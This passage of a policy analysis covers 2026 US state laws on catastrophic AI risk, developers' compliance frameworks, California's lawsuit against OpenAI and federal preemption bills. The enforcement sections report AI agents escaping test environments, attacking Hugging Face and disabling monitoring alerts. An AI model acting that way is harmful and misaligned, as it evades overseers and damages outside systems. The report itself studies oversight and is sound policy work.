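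Lehane says that the influence of the states with similar laws should make it easier to write their approach into federal law, which he hopes will happen. ARI agrees that a state text could become national this way, but it fears roughly that outcome because it doesn't think the text is good enough.

The laws' sponsors answer that a modest law can pass and gives later legislators something to build on. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that whenever a state adopts a measure such as mandatory model evaluation, safety advocates gain bargaining power in Washington. ARI could accept both arguments, since it objected to making SB 53 the national standard, not to California passing it. ARI's concern is most convincing when a governor who wants to weaken a stricter bill can point to a milder law elsewhere.

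### Critics who want Congress to take over

The R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* argues that four states, California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, "will call the shots for the entire nation, including the red states". R Street, a free-market think tank, made this argument in July 2025, just after the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. It wants Congress to replace state rules with one national framework, as it did for airlines and telecommunications, and thinks the United States will otherwise fall behind China.

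R Street's complaint about democracy is serious. Texans cannot vote in California, yet a California rule about how developers train their models changes the product Texans use. But Texans also have no say over a Californian company whose mistake could harm them. And if Congress removed the state laws without passing its own, the country would have no binding rule on catastrophic risk. R Street replies that inaction in Congress does not entitle states to run the national market.

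Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, call the new regulations unnecessary because every state already has consumer-protection and civil-rights laws. That argument may work against a bill about unfair hiring software, but it doesn't work against a bill about biological weapons, because those existing laws do not require a developer to assess whether its model could help someone build such a weapon.

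### What differences between states cost

Critics tend to count all AI bills together. The trade association CCIA found that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MultiState counted a similar number of bills, but only about a dozen, or roughly 1 percent, were on catastrophic risk. SB 53 was the only one of that dozen to have become law when CCIA published its count in November.

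The cost estimates have the same problem. Frazier and Thierer cite a forecast of more than 30,000 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output, but that forecast is for Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems. They also say a start-up may pay $6,000 in legal fees to change its privacy policy. For a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold in the catastrophic-risk laws, $6,000 is about a thousandth of one percent of revenue.

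CCIA's own estimate is far larger. The group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the figure were right, it would be weak evidence about rules that apply to only a handful of developers.

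R Street also cites a survey that found 57 definitions of AI or automated decision systems in state proposals. The catastrophic-risk laws have avoided this inconsistency. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the three main frontier bills of that summer already shared core transparency rules, and CSIS later saw signs of consensus on published safety frameworks. A company must still file separately in each state, but one framework can satisfy all three enacted laws.

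Future differences between state laws could cost developers more. If four states each required an evaluation by someone on their own approved list, a developer might need four evaluations of the same model. State laws can also contradict each other. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it. The three catastrophic-risk laws contain no comparable conflict. The patchwork argument is therefore a weak description of these laws, but it gives states a stronger reason to avoid duplicate or conflicting requirements in future ones.

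### Whether states can correct early mistakes

Anthropic's approach is safer if legislatures can repair rules that turn out badly, and Colorado shows that they can. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had yet ruled.

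A state can undo a bad rule, which is some comfort to people who want to experiment with strict ones. But a legislature can weaken a good rule as easily as a bad one, especially when it faces expensive litigation, so people who expect standards only to rise should be worried.

### Whether states have the expertise

Lehane argues that testing frontier models takes technical staff and access to classified systems that no state can fully match. Many state politicians partly agree. The National Governors Association said in November that Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Even Doug Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier AI bill, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He says states have stepped in because Congress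 has not acted.

Instead of testing models itself, a state can require developers to use outside specialists. Its officials then need only check that the specialists are independent and have had enough access. This takes less expertise than running the tests, but it still takes some. Anthropic wants officials to rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning, which requires officials to understand that reasoning. A small state might manage by accepting evaluators whom a larger state had approved.

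Lehane's point about classified information is harder to answer. An evaluator without access to it may be unable to tell whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon. A federal body would be better for such tests, if it actually ran them. In July, Lehane himself described the federal framework for testing models' cyber abilities as unfinished.

### Whether strict bills provoke a federal override

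Strictness does not seem to be the main reason Washington wants to override state AI laws, although a state that goes further than the others might still prompt it to override all of them. The White House was "categorically opposed" even to Fiefia's mild bill in Utah, which was broadly similar to SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast. The failed attempt to ban state AI regulation for ten years also came before any state had enacted a catastrophic-risk law.

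Pluribus News' *Blue states push toward de facto national AI safety standard* reports that Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May, although the administration had warned states to wait for a national framework. The administration wanted no new state laws, so copying California's text would not have satisfied it.

Strictness could matter more in Congress. A company that can accept three similar state laws has less reason to lobby for a federal override than one facing a fourth law it dislikes. But state laws also make an override harder to pass, because their supporters will want something in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged one House draft to be the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but still thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. So far, there is little evidence that passing a modest bill will protect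 a state's law from a federal override.

### A fourth state's choice

Suppose a state with no law on catastrophic risk is considering two drafts. One copies SB 315. The other adds a rule that a large frontier developer must have an outside evaluator assess each new frontier model and publish the findings before release. The developer could release the model regardless of the findings.

| | Copy of SB 315 | SB 315 with evaluation before release |
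|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Whether the developer kept to the law and its own framework | Also how dangerous the model is |
| When they check | Every year | Also before each new model |
| Extra work for a developer that already complies in Illinois | Another registration, more filings and a slightly longer audit | Also a separate evaluation of each new model |
| Effect on a launch | None | A delay if the evaluation is unfinished |
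| What the state needs | An office to receive reports, and lawyers | Also a way to judge evaluators |

OpenAI would want the state to match the last law. Its argument about delay is much stronger here than in Massachusetts, because this evaluation has to happen before release. If each evaluation took four weeks after the developer had finished its own tests, a model that helps hospitals find security flaws would reach them four weeks later. Developers could shorten the wait by giving evaluators access earlier, and the state could allow early access for hospitals and other defenders.

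Anthropic would probably favour the additional evaluation but might change the timing. Its framework calls for evaluators to review a developer's models and risk reports regularly, while the developer publishes test results when it releases a model. Regular evaluations would delay releases less, but people could be using a dangerous model for months before an evaluator looked at it.

ARI's reasoning also supports evaluation. SB 315 supplies the verification that ARI found missing in California, and the new evaluation would reveal more about the dangers. But under the draft, a developer could publish an evaluation that found serious dangers and still release the model immediately. To meet ARI's objection, the state would have to set a minimum safety standard or give someone the power to stop a release.

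R Street would reject both drafts and have the state wait for Congress. If the state insisted on acting, R Street's concern about conflicting rules would be a reason to choose the draft that copies the last state's law, since it adds few new requirements.

Copying Illinois's law would add little burden for developers but also change little, because they will already have to follow the same rules for Illinois. The state would get its own incident reports, and its attorney general could bring cases if Illinois did not. Requiring evaluation before release could make a real difference to safety, so it is the better choice for a state that can supervise evaluators. The legislature could avoid much of the duplication by accepting an evaluation done for another state or a federal agency, and by exempting minor updates to a model.

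A state without the staff to supervise evaluators would do better to copy SB 315 now and add evaluation later. By then, California's registry of AI auditors, due in 2029, might help the state find qualified people.

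## Whether developers follow state rules across the country

A few states can raise standards nationwide only if developers also follow those states' rules elsewhere. A developer might respond to a state law by publishing a document, changing how its staff work, or making its models less dangerous, and it can do the first without the other two. In the first year of California's SB 53, there was good evidence that developers published documents, some evidence about how their staff worked, and very little about whether their models became less dangerous. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect in 2026, so anything developers did that year to comply with them was early preparation.

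### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic says the framework sets out how it rates a model's abilities in each area of risk, what precautions follow, and how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. The company also kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on extreme risks that dates from 2023. The framework is for legal compliance, while the older policy describes what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

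OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to fit the laws of all three states, according to Mondaq. The company still assesses new models under its older Preparedness Framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |
| Document for state law | Frontier Compliance Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
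| Risks in the document for state law | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| How the company relates the two | The older policy may go further than the law | The newer document explains how existing practices meet legal requirements |

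Each company wrote one document to satisfy several governments. People in states without such a law can read it, and it describes the same models they use, so to that extent California's publication rule already has effect nationwide.

California's law may not be the only reason the companies published these frameworks, however. OpenAI's framework covers manipulation, which none of the three state laws lists as a route to catastrophic risk. The European Union's rules do cover it, so OpenAI probably wrote its framework partly for Europe. Anthropic says its framework also serves regulatory requirements other than SB 53. Both companies might have published something similar in 2026 even if no American state had acted.

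### What the law added to voluntary policies

For Anthropic, SB 53 mainly gave legal force to existing practices. The company says that much of its compliance framework grew out of what it had done for years, and that the law stops developers from quietly abandoning such commitments when competition intensifies. If Anthropic dropped a test from its compliance framework, it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could drop the same test from its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking SB 53, as long as it did not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

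Keeping two documents weakens the law's effect, because a cautious lawyer would put only the promises the company is sure to keep in the binding document and leave the more ambitious ones in the voluntary policy. SB 53 gives every developer a reason to do this, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did so deliberately.

The laws had less effect on what companies publish with each new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers whose system cards already contained the required information would comply without writing anything new. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use probably required more new work, but they are confidential, so nobody outside the companies and the state can tell whether they led any developer to handle an unreleased model more carefully.

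Incident reporting rules may have changed practice more at some companies than at others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, collected information on this shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI described formal response plans with thresholds for escalation and staff on call. The institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Google may have had an unpublished one. If not, it had to create a procedure by the California deadline, while OpenAI already had most of one.

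### OpenAI's missing risk ratings

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains the complaint. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each of the four risks, and each tier requires particular precautions. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

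OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It is therefore somewhat unclear which document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. Mondaq calls the newer document voluntary, but that label would not help OpenAI if it published the document to meet its legal duty. If OpenAI relied on the older Preparedness Framework instead, it would have to show that the framework covers every topic the law lists, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight.

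OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Its system cards would still seem incomplete, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. Neither a court nor the state appears to have ruled on the complaint.

The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, which anyone could check by looking for a rating in the system card. Outsiders could not have checked a promise merely to consider loss of control. OpenAI did do some safety work on Astra, since it rated the model "critical" for cyber risk under the older policy. But the missing tiers suggest that a company can publish a compliance document without making it part of how it releases models.

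### Google, Meta and xAI

No comparable independent review of Google, Meta or xAI seems to be public. The law firm Akerman estimates that the laws' heaviest duties apply to perhaps a dozen companies, so the two best-known cases are a small sample. They also probably make compliance look better than it is among all the companies covered. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and both companies endorsed the Illinois law, so failing to comply would embarrass them more than it would embarrass a company that had stayed silent.

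A case unrelated to catastrophic risk shows that a developer can restrict what a model produces in one place and not another. In January 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began investigating sexual images that people had made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, xAI said it had taken steps to reject requests for sexualised images of real people and was blocking users in jurisdictions where such images are illegal.

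### Whether developers left or withheld models

Opponents of SB 1047 predicted in 2024 that strict rules would drive AI companies out of California or lead them to withhold models there. SB 53 does not appear to have caused any developer to do either, although a small company might have left unnoticed. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco in November 2026 and had released several frontier models since the law took effect.

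Investors did not avoid California either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, or about 90 percent of all venture capital in the country. The article also says this was three times more than every other state combined. The two comparisons are inconsistent, because a 90 percent share would be nine times the rest, but either one puts California far ahead.

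This is good evidence against a sudden exodus, but weak evidence that strict rules do a state no harm. Half of the money was linked to two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which investors would probably have backed anywhere. SB 53 is also much milder than SB 1047, so the prediction about the stricter bill remains untested. Moving its offices would not have freed a company from SB 53, so staying does not show that it was content with the law.

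### The claim about 40 percent of the market

One argument that the three laws matter nationally is that California, New York and Illinois together have about 20 percent of the US population and 40 percent of the US AI market. The population figure is easy to confirm, since the states' shares are roughly 12, 6 and 4 percent, or 22 percent in total.

The second number is unclear because "AI market" could mean what customers in the three states spend on AI, what companies based there earn, or how much investment those companies receive. These measures would give very different results. California alone would far exceed 40 percent if the market were measured by venture capital, but a company's headquarters is a poor guide to where its customers are. Customers' spending is the only one of the three measures that affects what a developer would lose by leaving.

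Even a reliable figure for the three states' share of the market would help less than it seems to in predicting whether a developer would stay in them. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from American customers. The three states would account for $4 billion of that if they held 40 percent of the market and $2 billion if they held 20 percent. Either sum is far more than the cost of publishing a framework and filing reports, so the developer would stay.

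Whether a company that stays in a state follows its rule everywhere depends on whether it is cheaper to apply the rule nationally or only in the states that require it. Market share cannot show this either. A state with 4 percent of customers could change how a developer trains a model for everyone, while three states with 40 percent might change only what a chatbot shows to their own residents.

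### The first year of enforcement

The most important case of the year concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reports, but Attorney General Bonta's office opened an investigation outside that law and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company.

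California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping their test environment. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks.

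OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition includes unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support an unfair competition claim. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is the kind of failure SB 53 punishes if the policies were in the company's published framework.

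California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total might be much larger if a court counted misleading statements to millions of users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order on how it develops and tests models, which could affect the company more than any fine under SB 53.

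The case also bears on whether states go easy on an industry they depend on. The attorney general sued OpenAI even though the Los Angeles Times had reported that AI investment helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus and that OpenAI was one of the two companies linked to half of that investment.

Much less is known about how SB 53 itself has worked.

| Question about SB 53 | What was publicly known by late November 2026 |
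|---|---|
| How many incidents did developers report? | No known count; the first official summary is due from January 2027 |
| What did developers say about risk from internal use? | Nothing, because the summaries are confidential |
| Did the state impose any penalties? | None known |
| How many people enforce the law? | An estimate of eight from before it passed, but no known figure for hiring |

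Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 largely supported this prediction. The Midas Project found the missing risk ratings by reading OpenAI's publications, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The state obtained the figure of 80 losses of control during an investigation. It is not known whether OpenAI had reported any of them under SB 53.

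### Whether the state has enough staff

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for splitting oversight among existing bodies instead of creating a dedicated regulator. An official at the Office of Emergency Services who notices a worrying pattern in incident reports cannot bring a case. The attorney general's lawyers can, but they may not understand the technical details.

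Both offices have been adding expertise. Mediafax reports that early in 2026 Bonta was setting up an AI oversight and accountability programme inside his department. Michael Chen, one of the researchers behind a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Still, a second large case might stretch Bonta's department. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, as many people as the legislature's staff expected enforcement of all of SB 53 to require. In late September Bonta said that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

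The workload will also grow. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026.

### How to judge a framework and sort incident reports

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), published in November 2026, is a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice. According to the report, California still has to make several basic choices, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. Some of the report's contributors know the subject well but have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI, which the law regulates.

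Officials need frameworks with enough detail to check a developer's promises, while developers need room to change their methods. If a developer promises to run one named test of whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, officials can easily confirm that it ran the test, but the test may be useless a year later if new models all pass it. A promise to use "the best available tests" will not become outdated in the same way, but officials would have to know which tests are best. Ziosi and coauthors note that companies hold much of the technical expertise, which is why SB 53 leaves the design of safety measures to them. For the same reason, the state will struggle to judge whether a framework is good or only well written.

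Illinois will give part of this job to outside auditors from 2028, though Akerman is unsure whether enough qualified auditors will exist by then. Didech, the bill's House sponsor, expects large international accounting firms to help. They have experience checking whether a company followed its procedures but would need to hire people who understand frontier models.

Officials have similar trouble with incident reports. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Those details are often too few for an official to judge the incident. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. This might count as deception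 that materially increases catastrophic risk, or it might be a software fault that staff noticed within minutes. To tell which, an official would need to know what the agents were doing, how long they went unmonitored, and whether they could have reached anything dangerous.

If the state requires too little reporting, it will miss early warnings, but a much lower threshold would bring in many reports. If five developers each reported 80 losses of control in a year, the office would receive 400 reports, more than one a day. It would then need a quick way to tell which ones required a call to the company the same day.

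Other governments have not solved this problem. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) reviewed SB 53 and the European Union's rules, found no working criteria for when an AI incident should go beyond one country's authorities, and proposed eight. California could use similar criteria to decide which reports to pass to federal officials, though a serious incident within one state may need urgent attention even if it doesn't meet criteria for international incidents.

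### Whether the risks have fallen

The attack on Hugging Face came six months after SB 53 took effect and about two months after OpenAI published its framework. The law did not prevent it, but nobody knows whether there would have been more such incidents without the law. No reliable count exists for the years before 2026, and companies' disclosures since then are hard to interpret. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A rise in disclosures could therefore mean that more agents are escaping, or that companies are looking harder and admitting more.

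OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. It says it strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and on 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents even when their significance is uncertain. The stronger safeguards should protect people in every state, since an escaped agent can attack a computer anywhere. But it is hard to credit SB 53 with these changes, because they followed an embarrassing attack and intense public attention, and the law had not required OpenAI to report the attack.

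The Illinois audits should provide better evidence of whether companies keep their promises. To find out whether the promised measures make models safer, outsiders would have to test successive models for the same dangers, with the safeguards in place, and compare the results over several years.

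## How federal action and the Constitution limit the states

Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first takes place in 2028. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also forbid states to regulate a subject at all. By early December 2026, Congress had not used this power against state laws on catastrophic AI risk. The president had tried to restrain the states by executive order, and the Justice Department had backed lawsuits against two state AI laws, neither about catastrophic risk.

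### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. Supporters tried to save the ban in the Senate by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting laws that do not single out AI, and applying it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025). The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. If the House version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

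The moratorium was a ban without replacement rules. Bullock points out that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which free-market critics of state AI laws cite as a precedent, was much narrower. It stopped states from regulating rates, routes and services, but left them free to license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage. It also came after decades of experience with aviation. Bullock doubts that anyone can decide this early which AI problems the federal government should handle, just as nobody could have decided this for electricity in the 1880s.

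Republicans kept trying to block state AI laws. A House bill of September 2025, H.R. 5388, proposed another temporary moratorium, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports that in November President Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. After that also failed, the White House and House leaders considered adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

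### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with only one job, contesting the states' AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force.
- States with onerous laws would lose access to some federal broadband money, the "non-deployment" funds left over after they have paid for building networks.
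- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission had to look for ways to override state rules through their own powers.

An executive order directs the federal government but cannot by itself override state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress authorized the agency to make it. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts AI with airline fares and car emissions, where Congress itself displaced state rules. State AI laws stay in force until a court or Congress acts, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains, so a developer that ignored SB 53 because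 of the order would still be breaking the law.

The president has more power over AI models than over state laws about them, because Congress has passed statutes that he can use to restrict the models. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He thinks even this use of export controls may have been legally questionable.

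The threat to broadband money is also weaker than it looks, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and a president generally cannot add new ones without its permission. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Commerce Department's review was due on 11 March 2026 but was still stalled in May. Without the review, a legislature could not tell whether a bill on catastrophic risk would cost the state any federal money.

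### What the Justice Department and the courts have done

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, an internal memo gave three grounds for challenging state laws: they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, existing federal regulations override them, or they are otherwise unlawful. The argument that existing federal regulations override state laws is weak against the catastrophic-risk laws, because Congress has not passed a frontier safety law that they could conflict with.

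In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The FTC took up the subject out of concern that states were forcing AI models to change truthful answers. Even if that theory succeeded, it would be hard to apply to a duty to publish a safety framework or report a loss of control.

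The department's first case was xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) explains that xAI based its claims on free speech and interstate commerce, while the department argued that the law itself required discrimination and so violated the Equal Protection Clause. Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled on either set of claims.

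In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce realistic nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge declined to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling therefore does little to settle how far states can regulate AI, and xAI has appealed.

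The department does not appear to have sued over the catastrophic-risk laws of California, New York or Illinois. It may think these laws are harder to challenge, or it may be less interested in challenging them. Bullock writes that after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, senior administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI began to consider federal testing.

### From a three-year freeze to a proposed floor

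In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a statute under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but could still protect children, prosecute fraud and decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Some of its transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53 and would have extended California's approach to the whole country. It added outside audits every six months. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

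It was unclear what those words covered. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum expected the greatest effect on the three catastrophic-risk laws, but noted that many other laws affect both how companies build a model and how they offer it. For example, a chatbot law that required a company to retrain its model might count as regulating either. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the freeze would also cover a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI content.

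More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reports. The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026)).

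Obernolte and Trahan then moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets.

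The federal duties would be stricter than those in any of the three states:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a compliance audit every year. This would cover a start-up that had raised billions but earned little, which the state laws largely spare.
- The very largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a federally licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.
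- Theft of model weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and violations could cost $10 million a day.

The standard for adequate safeguards is less demanding than it sounds, because a model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a dangerous model by predicting great medical benefits. But state laws have no comparable test.

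The bill's list of subjects that states may not regulate covers disclosure, audits and reports, but not bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A state might therefore lose its existing mild rules but remain free to adopt the kind of ban that Newsom vetoed. A developer would argue that such a ban conflicts with the Commerce Department's power over dangerous models, and a court might agree. The list also omits whistleblower protection, so the California and Illinois rules on it would probably survive.

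Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would displace state laws immediately, although the federal system of outside assessors would take years to build. The clause also has no expiry date, unlike the freeze in the June draft.

On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the clause with a federal floor, which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. She had not published the new text by the end of November, and neither chamber had passed any version of the bill. In the Senate, a proposal from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also combines federal duties on catastrophic risk with preemption of state laws on the same subject, according to her office.

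Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further. But they will have 56 senators, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which senators use to block a vote. Trump could also veto such a bill, since his administration wants states to stop regulating AI development.

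### What each approach would do to the Illinois audit

The table applies the main federal proposals to the yearly audit in SB 315.

| Proposal | Effect on the Illinois audit | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, House version | Illinois could not enforce it for ten years | None |
| June 2026 draft, a temporary ceiling | Illinois probably could not enforce it for three years | An audit every six months, starting within a year of enactment |
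| FRONTIER Act as introduced, a permanent ceiling | Illinois probably could not enforce it | A yearly compliance audit, plus an assessment of safeguards at the very largest developers |
| Trahan's November proposal, a floor | Illinois could keep it where it protects people more than the federal rule | Probably similar to the FRONTIER Act |

The moratorium is the only one of these that would leave developers without any audit. Under a ceiling, passing the FRONTIER Act in early 2027 would end Illinois's audit requirement before any audits had started, while passing it in 2029 could end working state audits before the federal ones were ready. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal audits begin.

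The word "new" in the FRONTIER Act leaves some doubt about whether the Act covers Illinois's SB 315. Illinois could argue that a duty enacted in July 2026 is not a new obligation, and that the clause only stops states from adding more. But the clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, and the sponsors' summary makes clear that they meant to cover SB 315.

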